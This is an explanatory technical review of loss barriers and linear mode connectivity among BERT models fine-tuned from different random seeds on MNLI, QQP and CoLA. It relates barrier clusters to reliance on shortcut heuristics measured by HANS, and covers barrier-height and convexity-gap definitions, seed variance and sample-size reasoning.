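# Loss-barrier clusters among fine-tuned language models and the generalization heuristics they track

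## Fine-tuning, shortcut heuristics and loss barriers

Language models that start from the same weights and learn from the same labelled examples can apply different rules, even when their scores on ordinary test data are almost equal. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that such models can fall into groups. Averaging the weights of two models from the same group usually gives another good model, while averaging across groups tends to give a worse one. A model's group also predicts how heavily it relies on shallow cues, such as the words that two sentences share.

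### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the random seed

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output, and training adjusts these weights. Developers usually train language models in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses a large body of unlabelled text, and the second, fine-tuning, continues the training on a much smaller labelled dataset for one task.

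The network in the finding above is BERT, which Google released in 2018. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They hid 15 percent of the word pieces in each passage and trained the network to predict them from the text on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether the second of two stretches of text really followed the first. Juneja and colleagues used the smaller of the two main versions, which has 110 million weights.

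Turning BERT into a classifier only requires adding a linear classifier to it. Every input begins with a special marker, and at that position the network's last layer produces a list of 768 numbers. The linear classifier multiplies this list by a matrix to get one score per label. With three labels the matrix has 2,304 entries, and these are the only weights that pretraining has not already set. Fine-tuning adjusts them together with all the others. A run takes a few hours at most on a single graphics processor, so researchers can repeat it a hundred times.

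Each repetition gets its own random seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator. The seed determines the starting values of the classifier matrix and the order of the training examples. Order matters because the program adjusts the weights after every small batch of examples (32 in the original BERT recipe), and each adjustment depends on the weights produced by the earlier ones. Sibling runs are fine-tuning runs that share pretrained weights and data but differ in seed.

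Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran several restarts and kept the best. The differences between those restarts were visible in ordinary test scores. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) described 100 models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT that scored within little more than a point of each other on ordinary test data, but far apart on sentences where word order decides the answer.

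### Three tasks and their diagnostic sets

The original work on barriers between siblings used three English classification tasks. One is MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), where the task is to judge whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from sources such as fiction, government documents and telephone calls. Crowdworkers then wrote three hypotheses for each premise: one that must be true if the premise is true (labeled entailment), one that must be false (contradiction), and one that could be either (neutral). For example, "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him", so that pair is labeled entailment. The training set has 392,702 pairs.

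QQP (Quora Question Pairs) contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora, and the task is to decide whether the two questions in a pair are duplicates, as "How can I learn to cook?" and "What is the best way to learn cooking?" would be. CoLA (the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) is a grammar dataset. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) collected its 10,657 example sentences from the linguistics literature, along with the original authors' judgments of whether each is acceptable. For example, "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable, but "Betsy buttered at the toast" is not.

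A high score on in-domain test data, which come from the same distribution as the training data, does not show how a model reaches its answers. The model may use a heuristic, a simple rule that gives the right answer on most training examples but the wrong one on examples built to violate it. Researchers check for this with diagnostic sets, on which a model that relies on a given heuristic will fail. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), the standard diagnostic set for MNLI. HANS tests for three heuristics, each of which leads a model to answer "entailment" too readily.

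| Heuristic | Rule | A pair where the rule is right | A pair where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The hypothesis follows if all its words occur in the premise, in any order | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | The hypothesis follows if it is an unbroken stretch of the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
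| Constituent | The hypothesis follows if it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues kept the three separate in their test set, so no pair written for one heuristic also fits a narrower one. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that remain plausible when the subject and object are swapped, because a model could otherwise reject a sentence like "The book read the student" as absurd without using the premise.

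HANS-LO is the lexical overlap part of HANS. Unless stated otherwise, HANS-LO accuracy means accuracy on the pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer. A model that always follows the heuristic scores zero on these pairs, and random guessing between "entailment" and "non-entailment" scores 50 percent.

Training on MNLI can produce such a rule because the rule gives the right label for most of the training pairs it applies to. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs in which every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise. The label was entailment in 2,158 of them and something else in 261, so the lexical overlap rule is right 89 percent of the time where it applies. The subsequence rule (1,274 against 72) and the constituent rule (1,004 against 58) are right about 95 percent of the time. The 261 counterexamples are weaker evidence against the lexical overlap rule than their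 number suggests, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with a second shortcut that treats a missing negation as a sign of contradiction.

Pairs with complete overlap make up only 0.6 percent of the training set. The strict rule is right on most of these pairs and doesn't apply to the others. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) likewise describes such overlap as somewhat uncommon but a strong signal for entailment. Overlap can also be partial, and *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) defines it as the share of hypothesis words that appear in the premise. The rarity of complete overlap helps the shortcut persist, because a model that got all 261 counterexamples wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy.

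QQP has a similar gap. In roughly 1,000 of its pairs, both questions contain exactly the same words, and 80 percent of those pairs are paraphrases, according to *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019). They built PAWS-QQP by swapping words within Quora questions, using a language model to keep the results fluent and human raters to judge the meaning. This produced pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" A BERT model that scored over 90 percent on QQP scored 33 percent on PAWS-QQP. About 31 percent of PAWS-QQP pairs are paraphrases, so answering "duplicate" every time would have done almost as well.

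Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised that score to 85 percent without hurting performance on QQP. BERT can evidently learn to use word order when it needs to in order to fit the training data. Fitting ordinary QQP or MNLI data barely requires word order, so sibling models can learn different rules.

CoLA's out-of-domain set is a less targeted test. Warstadt and colleagues took the training sentences from 17 publications and reserved 1,049 sentences from six others for evaluation only, to detect models that had fitted the particular sources and grammatical phenomena in the training data. Nobody designed these sentences to break a named heuristic, so a low score shows that a model's grammar judgments transfer badly but doesn't identify the rule it follows. The labels are also somewhat noisy. On a sample of 200 CoLA sentences, the majority judgment of five linguistics doctoral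 students differed from the published one 13 percent of the time.

### Loss on the line between two models

Training reduces the loss, which for a classifier is high when the model assigns low probability to the correct labels. Every setting of the weights has a loss. If a network had only two weights, one could draw them as east-west and north-south position on a map, with loss as altitude. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and moves mostly downhill, by a route that depends on the random seed. A landscape with 110 million weights is impossible to draw in full, but computing a cross-section of it takes little compute.

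Linear interpolation does this. Take two finished siblings, A and B, and form a new model in which every weight is, say, 70 percent of its value in A plus 30 percent of its value in B. Measure the loss of this mixture without any further training. Repeating the step for proportions from all A to all B gives a curve, and two typical shapes look like this:

```
 loss                              loss
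  |         _...._                  |
  |       .'      '.                |
  |      /          \               |
  |    .'            '.             |
  |   A                B            |   A                C
  |                                 |    '-..________..-'
  +----------------------           +----------------------
      0      0.5       1                0      0.5       1
      share of B's weights              share of C's weights

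      a barrier                         no barrier
```

The hump on the left is a barrier. On the right, the loss stays low throughout and may even dip below both ends. Linear mode connectivity means that the line between two trained models has no appreciable barrier.

The average of two good models can be a bad one, because weights work in combination and averaging can break the combinations. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b, and the task is to multiply the input by 4. The settings a = b = 2 and a = b = −2 both solve the task perfectly, but their average, a = b = 0, outputs zero for every input. Since the two solutions compute the same function, a loss barrier between two models does not prove that they behave differently. Showing that they do requires separate evidence, such as scores on a diagnostic set.

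Two models must also be joined by a straight line of low loss to count as part of the same group. Earlier work had shown that a curved path of nearly constant loss generally joins independently trained image networks, even where the straight line between them crosses a barrier, so counting any low-loss path would put almost all good models in one group. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, therefore reserved the word "basin" for regions that contain the straight lines between their points, with nearly level loss inside and higher loss just outside. Similarly, a basin here is a set of models whose weighted averages all have low loss, within a stated tolerance.

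### The one-basin expectation

Before 2022, the evidence on linear connectivity came almost entirely from image classification, and it suggested that models with a shared start end up in a single basin. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced the basic experiment, called instability analysis, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different random data order and different random alterations of the images. They then interpolated between the weights of the two trained networks and recorded how far the error rose above the average of the endpoints. If the rise stayed below two percentage points, they counted the network as stable to training noise from the step where the copies split.

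When the copies split at the start of training, only a small network for handwritten digits was stable. For the larger networks, error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. ResNet-20, an image network, became stable when the split came after 3 percent of training, and the much larger ResNet-50 when it came after 20 percent.

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which might have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues checked this on two of the networks by giving the copies a full-length training run after the split, and the instability hardly changed. So something about the network's state early in training determines which linearly connected region it will end in. *Model Merging* (2026), a survey of ways to combine trained networks, still uses this experiment to introduce the loss barrier.

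A pretrained network has already had a lot of training, so models fine-tuned from it might be stable from the first step. Frankle's experiment doesn't establish this, since its early training was on the same task as the rest. Neyshabur and colleagues tested it directly by taking a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuning it on chest X-rays and on photographs, clip art and quick sketches of everyday objects. They generally saw no barrier between two fine-tuned runs, and some mixtures of the two did slightly better than either run alone. They saw clear barriers between two runs trained from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights.

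Other measurements supported this. On the photographs, the final weights of two fine-tuned runs were 193 apart, compared with 815 for two runs from random weights. The fine-tuned pairs also made similar mistakes. On the chest X-rays, a standard 0-to-1 measure of similarity between internal features gave 0.82 in one of the early layers for the fine-tuned pair and less than 0.01 for the pair trained from random weights. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that pretrained weights guide training into one flat basin.

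That conclusion is limited because the main comparisons joined two runs at a time, which is a weak test for a second basin that few runs enter. If one run in ten ended up there, two runs picked at random would still share a basin 82 percent of the time. The study also covered only images, and it noted that transfer in text differs in the nature of the data, the pretraining methods and how far the pretraining data lie from the final task.

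Many researchers nonetheless took this result as general. By 2022, according to Juneja and colleagues, they usually presumed that transfer learning ensures linear connectivity between runs. But Juneja and colleagues found large barriers between some pairs of BERT models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and almost none between others. They suggested that fine-tuning from a pretrained model may tend to end in one of a few basins, rather than always in the same one.

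Later work supports a weaker form of the old expectation. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, though for some language models longer pretraining made fine-tuning less stable. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists two settings in which linear connectivity is common, one where the two networks share an early stretch of training and one where their weights have been deliberately realigned. Linear connectivity is still not guaranteed, so the only way to know whether a new batch of siblings has it is to measure it.

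## Training sibling runs and scoring which heuristic each one uses

Comparing barriers with behavior requires a set of sibling runs and a score for the rule that each run follows. For MNLI, Juneja and colleagues reused the 100 fine-tuned models from McCoy and colleagues, whose weights are public.

### One hundred runs of BERT on MNLI

McCoy and colleagues trained each run for three epochs (passes) over the ordinary MNLI training set, changing only the random seed between runs. Earlier studies of variation between seeds had instead used artificial tasks whose training sets deliberately left out certain examples.

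The 100 runs had accuracies between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the 9,815 in-domain pairs of the MNLI development set. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the pairs. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 526. Some of those 526 have doubtful labels, and others require counting or world knowledge. A few have high word overlap but a label other than entailment, as one would expect if all the runs relied on overlap to some degree.

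On HANS-LO, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 12 points. The runs varied much less on the pairs that violate the subsequence heuristic (1 to 14 percent) and the constituent heuristic (3 to 24 percent). Results also differ a good deal between the five constructions in HANS-LO. The last column below gives mean accuracy on pairs with the same construction where the heuristic gives the right answer; HANS has no such pairs for the subject-object swap.

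| Construction | A pair where the heuristic is wrong | Lowest run (%) | Highest run (%) | Mean (%) | Mean where the heuristic is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 66 | 19 | – |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. → The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 | 100 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. → The author saw the judge. | 9 | 67 | 33 | 99 |
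| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. → The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 72 | 45 | 83 |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. → The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 4 | 1 | 100 |

The swap pairs require only telling a subject from an object, yet one run got two thirds of them right and another got none. On passives, all 100 runs almost always followed the heuristic. Juneja and colleagues call runs with low diagnostic scores "heuristic models" and runs with high scores "generalizing models". "Generalizing" is relative, since even the best run here barely passes 50 percent on HANS-LO.

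McCoy and colleagues guessed that the cause was a loss surface with many local minima, low points from which every small step leads uphill. They thought training was about equally likely to reach any of these minima, so the random seed would determine, more or less arbitrarily, which one a run reached. As remedies, they suggested models with stronger built-in preferences and training sets that cover more linguistic constructions. They did not measure the loss surface, so their guess remained untested.

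Juneja and colleagues trained their own siblings for the other two tasks. The 100 QQP runs followed the same recipe as the MNLI runs (three epochs, learning rate 0.00002) and took about 500 hours of GPU time. The 48 CoLA runs took only about 10 hours because the dataset is small. For CoLA they switched to a different training program, which apparently gave every run the same initial classifier, so these siblings differ only in data order. They chose this program because its default settings produced more pronounced barriers. That is reasonable for studying what barriers correlate with, but it makes the CoLA runs poor evidence of how common barriers are in general.

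### Turning HANS answers into a score

An MNLI model chooses among three labels, but HANS has only two because McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment". They did this because the line between the two was often unclear. For example, given the premise "The judge helped the actor", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, since the two may have helped each other. But a reader would normally take the premise to imply that the actor didn't help the judge, which makes the hypothesis something like a contradiction.

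Their scoring rule takes the model's highest-scoring label and counts either neutral or contradiction as non-entailment. An alternative is to add the neutral and contradiction probabilities together and compare the sum with entailment. If a model gives 40 percent to entailment, 35 to neutral and 25 to contradiction, the first rule gives "entailment" and the second gives "non-entailment". The choice made little difference in practice because the models almost always gave more than half the probability to one label. Merging neutral and contradiction before training also gave similar results. Juneja and colleagues compared the entailment score with the larger of the other two, which is equivalent to the first rule.

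Reading HANS-LO accuracy alone is a bigger risk. A model that answers "non-entailment" to everything scores 100 percent on HANS-LO but zero on the pairs where the heuristic is right, so the two accuracies have to be read together. Juneja and colleagues found that, for every heuristic, runs that do better on the pairs that violate it tend to do worse on the pairs consistent with it.

Accuracy on the consistent lexical overlap pairs stayed between 93 and 98 percent across the 100 MNLI runs. The run with the lowest HANS-LO score answered "entailment" to about 95 percent of the violating pairs and at most 98 percent of the consistent ones, so it hardly distinguished them. The best run answered "entailment" to about 45 percent of the violating pairs and at least 93 percent of the consistent ones. Random guessing would not produce that gap, even though the run's HANS-LO score of 55 percent is close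 to chance.

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, combined the two figures into one score, called HEUR:

```
HEUR = accuracy on heuristic-consistent examples
       − accuracy on heuristic-violating examples
```

A model that always follows the heuristic gets 100, and the average MNLI run gets 96 − 28 = 68. Lower scores are meant to be better, but a perfect model and one that guesses at random both score 0, because both answer "entailment" half the time. With two labels and equally many examples of each, HEUR equals twice the percentage of "entailment" answers, minus 100. (The average run answers "entailment" on 96 percent of the entailed examples and 72 percent of the others, or 84 percent overall, and 2 × 84 − 100 = 68.) HEUR thus measures how often a model answers "entailment", and the two separate accuracies are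 needed to judge whether those answers are correct.

### How many runs are enough

A small set of runs may include none from the smaller cluster. If a share p of all runs belongs to that cluster, n independent runs will all fall outside it with probability (1 − p)^n. In the MNLI population, 12 of the 100 runs fell into the smaller cluster. If the true share is 12 percent, the chance of missing the cluster is about 28 percent with 10 runs (0.88^10) and about 4 percent with 25 runs (0.88^25).

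Detecting rarer groups takes far more runs. Only one of the 48 CoLA runs stood apart from the rest. If that is the true rate, a new set of 48 runs would contain no such run about 36 percent of the time, and it would take 143 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent.

Even these numbers are somewhat optimistic, because they count the group as found once a single member appears. Testing whether models of that kind connect to each other requires at least two. With a 12 percent share, 25 runs yield fewer than two members 18 percent of the time, and 40 runs about 4 percent of the time. The shares are also estimates. Finding 12 in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 7 to 20 percent, and at 7 percent, 25 runs would miss the group entirely 16 percent of the time. Finding one in 48 is compatible with a true share from under 0.1 percent to about 11 percent.

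### Separating real differences from test-set noise

Two models of equal quality can score differently on a test set because each may happen to miss different examples, and a few thousand examples are too few for these chance differences to cancel out completely. A simple check is to split the test set in half. If the runs that do well on one half have no advantage on the other, their lead was due to chance.

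In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) uses this idea to estimate how much true error, the error rate on an unlimited supply of examples from the same source, varies between runs. Across many training runs, e is the share that get a given test example wrong, and n is the number of test examples. If mistakes on different examples were unrelated, the variance of test error between runs would be the sum of e(1 − e) over all examples, divided by n². Subtracting this from the observed variance and multiplying by n/(n − 1) gives the estimated variance in true error.

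Jordan fine-tuned both sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small dataset of sentence pairs that either are or are not paraphrases.

| Model | Standard deviation of test error (points) | Estimated standard deviation of true error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Real differences between runs accounted for only about 7 percent of the variance in BERT-base's test scores, compared with 86 percent for BERT-large. Picking the best BERT-base run would therefore have been close to useless. The top 15 percent of runs on the validation set beat the average on the test set by just 0.09 points.

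That finding does not contradict the HANS results, which also come from BERT-base, because HANS is out-of-domain and Jordan names a shift between training and test data as an exception. Among 1,000 image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object.

In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained each of several models ten times on MNLI and split the variance in their MNLI and HANS scores in the same way. For BERT-base, the standard deviation on MNLI was 0.24 points, and unrelated mistakes alone would have produced 0.18. On HANS it was 1.51 points, and unrelated mistakes alone would have produced only 0.10. Applying the subtraction above to these figures leaves about 44 percent of the variance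 as real on MNLI and over 99 percent on HANS. Stopping some runs at a bad moment explains little of the spread on HANS, since the standard deviation only fell from 1.57 to 1.51 when they chose each run's stopping point by its score on a separate part of HANS.

The 1.51-point figure looks small beside the 12 points on HANS-LO mainly because it comes from scores averaged over all of HANS, where five of the six categories barely vary. The overall HANS score is therefore a poor way to check whether runs learned different rules.

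Zhou and colleagues trace the instability to examples whose predictions change together. Pairs from one template share their structure and much of their vocabulary, so a run tends to get most of them right or most of them wrong. This helps identify which rule a model uses, but it also makes the 5,000 pairs in HANS-LO closer to five tests than to 5,000. The differences between runs would recur on new sentences from the same templates, but the figures don't show how the same runs would handle a construction that HANS leaves out.

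### Seed effects in later fine-tuning studies

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 relative of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points on QQP and over 18 points on one version of RTE, a small entailment dataset. A spread as large as RTE's usually means that some runs failed to learn the task at all, rather than that they learned it by a different rule. The study also measured how often two runs are both right on the same example, but some of those figures cannot be correct. On MRPC, the runs average 90 percent accuracy, so two runs must both be right on at least about 80 percent of the examples, but the paper reports 52 percent.

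Evidence from current models is thinner, because few groups can afford many runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained Qwen3.6, an open-weight model with 36 billion parameters, to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, a larger gap than any effect of data or recipe they were studying. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. On the logic questions, changing the seed once cut a model's accuracy on statements whose correct answer was "true" from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, while its accuracy on the "false" and "unknown" ones stayed about the same. The model had become much less likely to answer "true", a shift that an average over all the questions would have partly hidden.

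Three runs are too few to distinguish a wide spread of scores from two separate groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used 80 seeds per setting. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, randomized the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the data, the smaller models split into two groups. One scored near zero because it never learned to answer in the right format, and the other scored at least 25 percent, the level of random guessing. A mean over the 80 runs would describe hardly any of them. The researchers confirmed the split with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of scores departs from the closest single-peaked distribution. These runs are only loosely comparable to siblings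 of BERT, because randomizing whole layers disturbs a model far more than a new classifier does, and the split concerns answer format rather than a reasoning shortcut.

Results also vary between runs outside ordinary benchmarks. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the harmfulness score of a one-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 over five runs on the same data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that when 40 percent of the training labels were wrong, one Llama-2 run showed no damage, another lost 11 percent and a third collapsed.

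Recording the seed does not make a run repeatable. In *AQLoRA* (2026), three runs with the same seed varied about as much (standard deviation 0.24 points) as six runs with different seeds (0.25 points), because the GPU's arithmetic was not fully deterministic. Anyone who plans to measure barriers later should therefore save the weights of every run.

McCoy and colleagues also conjectured that repeating pretraining for each run would increase the variation even more. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found this in a small artificial setting. They pretrained 278 small networks on geometric facts about cities, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each on a new task. Final pretraining losses were within 5 percent of each other, but accuracy on city combinations absent from the fine-tuning data ranged from 7 to 50 percent.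 Changing the fine-tuning seed mattered much less, except for networks near the borderline. If large language models behave the same way, the mix of heuristics among a hundred siblings describes the one checkpoint they started from, and another pretraining run of the same architecture could give a different mix.

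## Measuring the barrier between two runs

Juneja and colleagues measured the barrier between each pair of siblings, A and B, as follows:

1. Draw 512 labelled examples at random from the task's in-domain data, such as the MNLI validation set.
2. Build eleven models along the line between A and B. In each one, every weight equals α times its value in A plus (1 − α) times its value in B, with α going from 0 to 1 in steps of one tenth.
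3. Run all eleven models on the same 512 examples and record the average loss of each.
4. Calculate from the eleven losses how far the curve rises.

The loss on a single example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. An average loss of 0.35 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 70 percent, and 0.45 to 64 percent. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the three MNLI labels has a loss of 1.10. Evaluating every point on the line with the same examples reduces error, because an unusually hard sample raises all eleven losses together and most of that rise cancels in the subtraction.

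### Barrier height and convexity gap

The usual measure is barrier height, which Entezari and colleagues defined in 2021. Writing L for the loss of a model, it is

```
BH(A, B) = the maximum, over all α from 0 to 1, of
           L(αA + (1 − α)B) − [αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)]
```

The term in square brackets is the weighted average of the two endpoint losses. Plotted against α, it is a straight line (a chord) joining the two ends of the loss curve. The barrier height is the furthest the curve rises above this chord.

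Papers define the barrier slightly differently. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the plain average of the endpoint losses instead of the weighted average. The two versions agree only when A and B have equal loss. If the loss climbs in a straight line from 0.30 at A to 0.50 at B, subtracting the plain average of 0.40 from the peak loss of 0.50 gives a barrier of 0.10 even though the curve has no hump, while the weighted version gives zero.

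Barrier height can miss a ridge when both runs lie above the lowest points near them. Suppose the eleven losses are these:

| α | 0 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Both ends have a loss of 0.45, so the chord is flat at 0.45. The curve never rises above the chord, so the barrier height is 0, even though the curve has two low points, at positions 0.2 and 0.8, with a ridge between them.

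Juneja and colleagues introduced the convexity gap to detect such ridges. It is the largest barrier height on any sub-segment of the line:

```
CG(A, B) = the maximum of BH(P, Q)
           over all points P and Q on the line from A to B
```

On the sub-segment from 0.2 to 0.8, both ends have a loss of 0.35 and the midpoint has a loss of 0.45, so the barrier height is 0.10. No other sub-segment has a higher barrier, because no loss on the curve exceeds 0.45 and no chord lies below 0.35, so the convexity gap is 0.10. Calculating it requires no new model evaluations, only a check of the 45 sub-segments that have at least one measured point between their ends.

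The convexity gap suits the question Juneja and colleagues asked, which was whether two runs can reach the same low point along straight lines on which the loss never rises. In the example they cannot, because going downhill from one end leads to the low point at 0.2 and from the other to the one at 0.8. Real runs of the same kind can plausibly produce such curves. Mixing the weights of two such MNLI runs often lowered the in-domain loss, so the runs themselves were not at the lowest points nearby.

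A third candidate is the area under the curve after subtracting the curve's lowest value from every point. The table applies all three measures to the example and to two simpler curves.

| Shape of the curve | Barrier height | Area | Convexity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two valleys with a ridge between them (the example) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| One valley, falling steadily from 0.45 to 0.35 at the midpoint and rising back | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
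| One hump, rising steadily from 0.35 to 0.45 at the midpoint and falling back | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The area is the same for all three curves because it also includes the height of the ends above a valley. The convexity gap is the only measure that is zero for the single valley and positive for both curves with a ridge.

The gap is also sensitive to noise. It can never be negative, and taking the maximum over many sub-segments turns random unevenness in the curve into a small positive value. Readers should therefore treat gaps below a stated tolerance as zero.

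### Convex basins and averages of three or more models

That tolerance, ε (epsilon), appears in the formal definition of a basin that Juneja and colleagues used. An ε-convex basin is a set S of weight settings that contains the straight line between any two of its points and satisfies a condition on averages. For any points w₁, …, wₖ in S, and any non-negative shares α₁, …, αₖ that add up to 1,

```
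L(α₁w₁ + … + αₖwₖ) ≤ ε + α₁L(w₁) + … + αₖL(wₖ)
```

In an ε-convex basin, the loss of a weighted average of models exceeds the same weighted average of their losses by at most ε. Several trained models form such a basin if the region made up of all their weighted averages meets this condition. When ε = 0, the loss is convex (bowl-shaped or flat) throughout the region.

The convexity gap between any two models in such a basin is at most ε. The proof is short:

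1. Let A and B be in the basin, and let P and Q be any two points on the line between them. P and Q are also in the basin, because it contains the whole line.
2. Apply the condition to P and Q alone: L(αP + (1 − α)Q) ≤ ε + αL(P) + (1 − α)L(Q) for every α from 0 to 1. This means that BH(P, Q) ≤ ε.
3. CG(A, B) is the largest of these barrier heights, so it is at most ε too.

A gap clearly above ε thus rules out a shared ε-convex basin, but a gap below ε does not establish one, because pairwise measurements cover only the edges of the region between three or more models. For example, suppose that mixing three models in shares a, b and c gives a loss of 27abc. On the line between any two of them, the third share is zero, so the loss is zero along the whole line and all three convexity gaps are zero. But the equal average of the three models has a loss of 27 × ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 1.

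BERT siblings show a milder version of this. Juneja and colleagues mapped the MNLI loss over the plane through three models at a time. When the three included both heuristic and generalizing models, a large central barrier extended into the edges joining the two kinds. When all three were of one kind, there was still a smaller central barrier. Anyone averaging more than two runs should therefore also measure the loss of the average. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes STE-MM, a 2025 method for combining several models, whose developers checked both the pairwise barriers and the loss of the overall average.

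Pairwise gaps also don't behave like ordinary distances. Suppose a valley is L-shaped, with B at the corner and A and C at the two ends. The lines from A to B and from B to C stay in the valley, but the line from A to C crosses the hill inside the corner. A and C can then be far apart even though both are close to B, which ordinary distances don't allow. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) found a related mismatch among 50 small transformers (BERT's type of network) trained on a number-theory problem. The researchers tried to arrange the models as points whose distances matched the measured barriers. The fit stopped improving at 15 to 20 dimensions, and a clear mismatch remained even at 49. A clustering algorithm therefore has to handle cases where one run connects well to two others that have a barrier between them.

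### Cost, and which measure predicts behavior best

Juneja and colleagues used 114 GPU-hours to measure the barrier between every pair among 100 runs. That is 4,950 pairs, or about 83 seconds per pair if the program measured each pair once. They did this four times, once for MNLI and three times for QQP at different stages of fine-tuning. Measuring the 48 CoLA runs took another 28 GPU-hours. With the 510 GPU-hours of fine-tuning for QQP and CoLA, the total was about 994 GPU-hours.

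The GPU time needed grows roughly with the square of the number of runs. At the same rate, 40 runs (780 pairs) would take about 18 GPU-hours and 25 runs (300 pairs) about 7. Below a few dozen runs, fine-tuning is likely to take more GPU time than the measurement.

To compare measures, Juneja and colleagues used each one to cluster the MNLI runs. They scored every run by how much closer it was to one cluster's center than to the other's, and correlated this score with HANS-LO accuracy.

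| Measure | Correlation with HANS-LO accuracy |
|---|---|
| Barrier height | −0.49 |
| Area under the curve | −0.49 |
| Convexity gap, with only 256 examples | −0.65 |

The minus signs only reflect the order in which the distances were subtracted. Barrier height accounts for about 24 percent of the variance in HANS-LO accuracy, and the convexity gap accounts for about 42 percent. The table understates the gap's advantage, because using half of the 512 examples weakened its correlation, though every run stayed in the same cluster. The area measure matched barrier height on correlation but gave much blurrier clusters.

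All of these figures come from the same 100 runs, which the researchers who proposed the gap used to test their own measure, so the size of its advantage could differ on other tasks. The Euclidean distance between two runs' weights also predicted HANS-LO accuracy well, which makes it a rival explanation for the clusters.

### Barriers between equivalent models

Two networks that compute the same function can still have a barrier between them, because one may have the other's neurons in a different order. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute the absolute value of its input x. One neuron multiplies x by 1, the other by −1, each replaces negative results with zero, and the network adds the two outputs. Swapping the neurons doesn't change the function. But averaging the weights of the original network and its swapped copy gives both neurons an input weight of (1 − 1)/2 =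 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every x.

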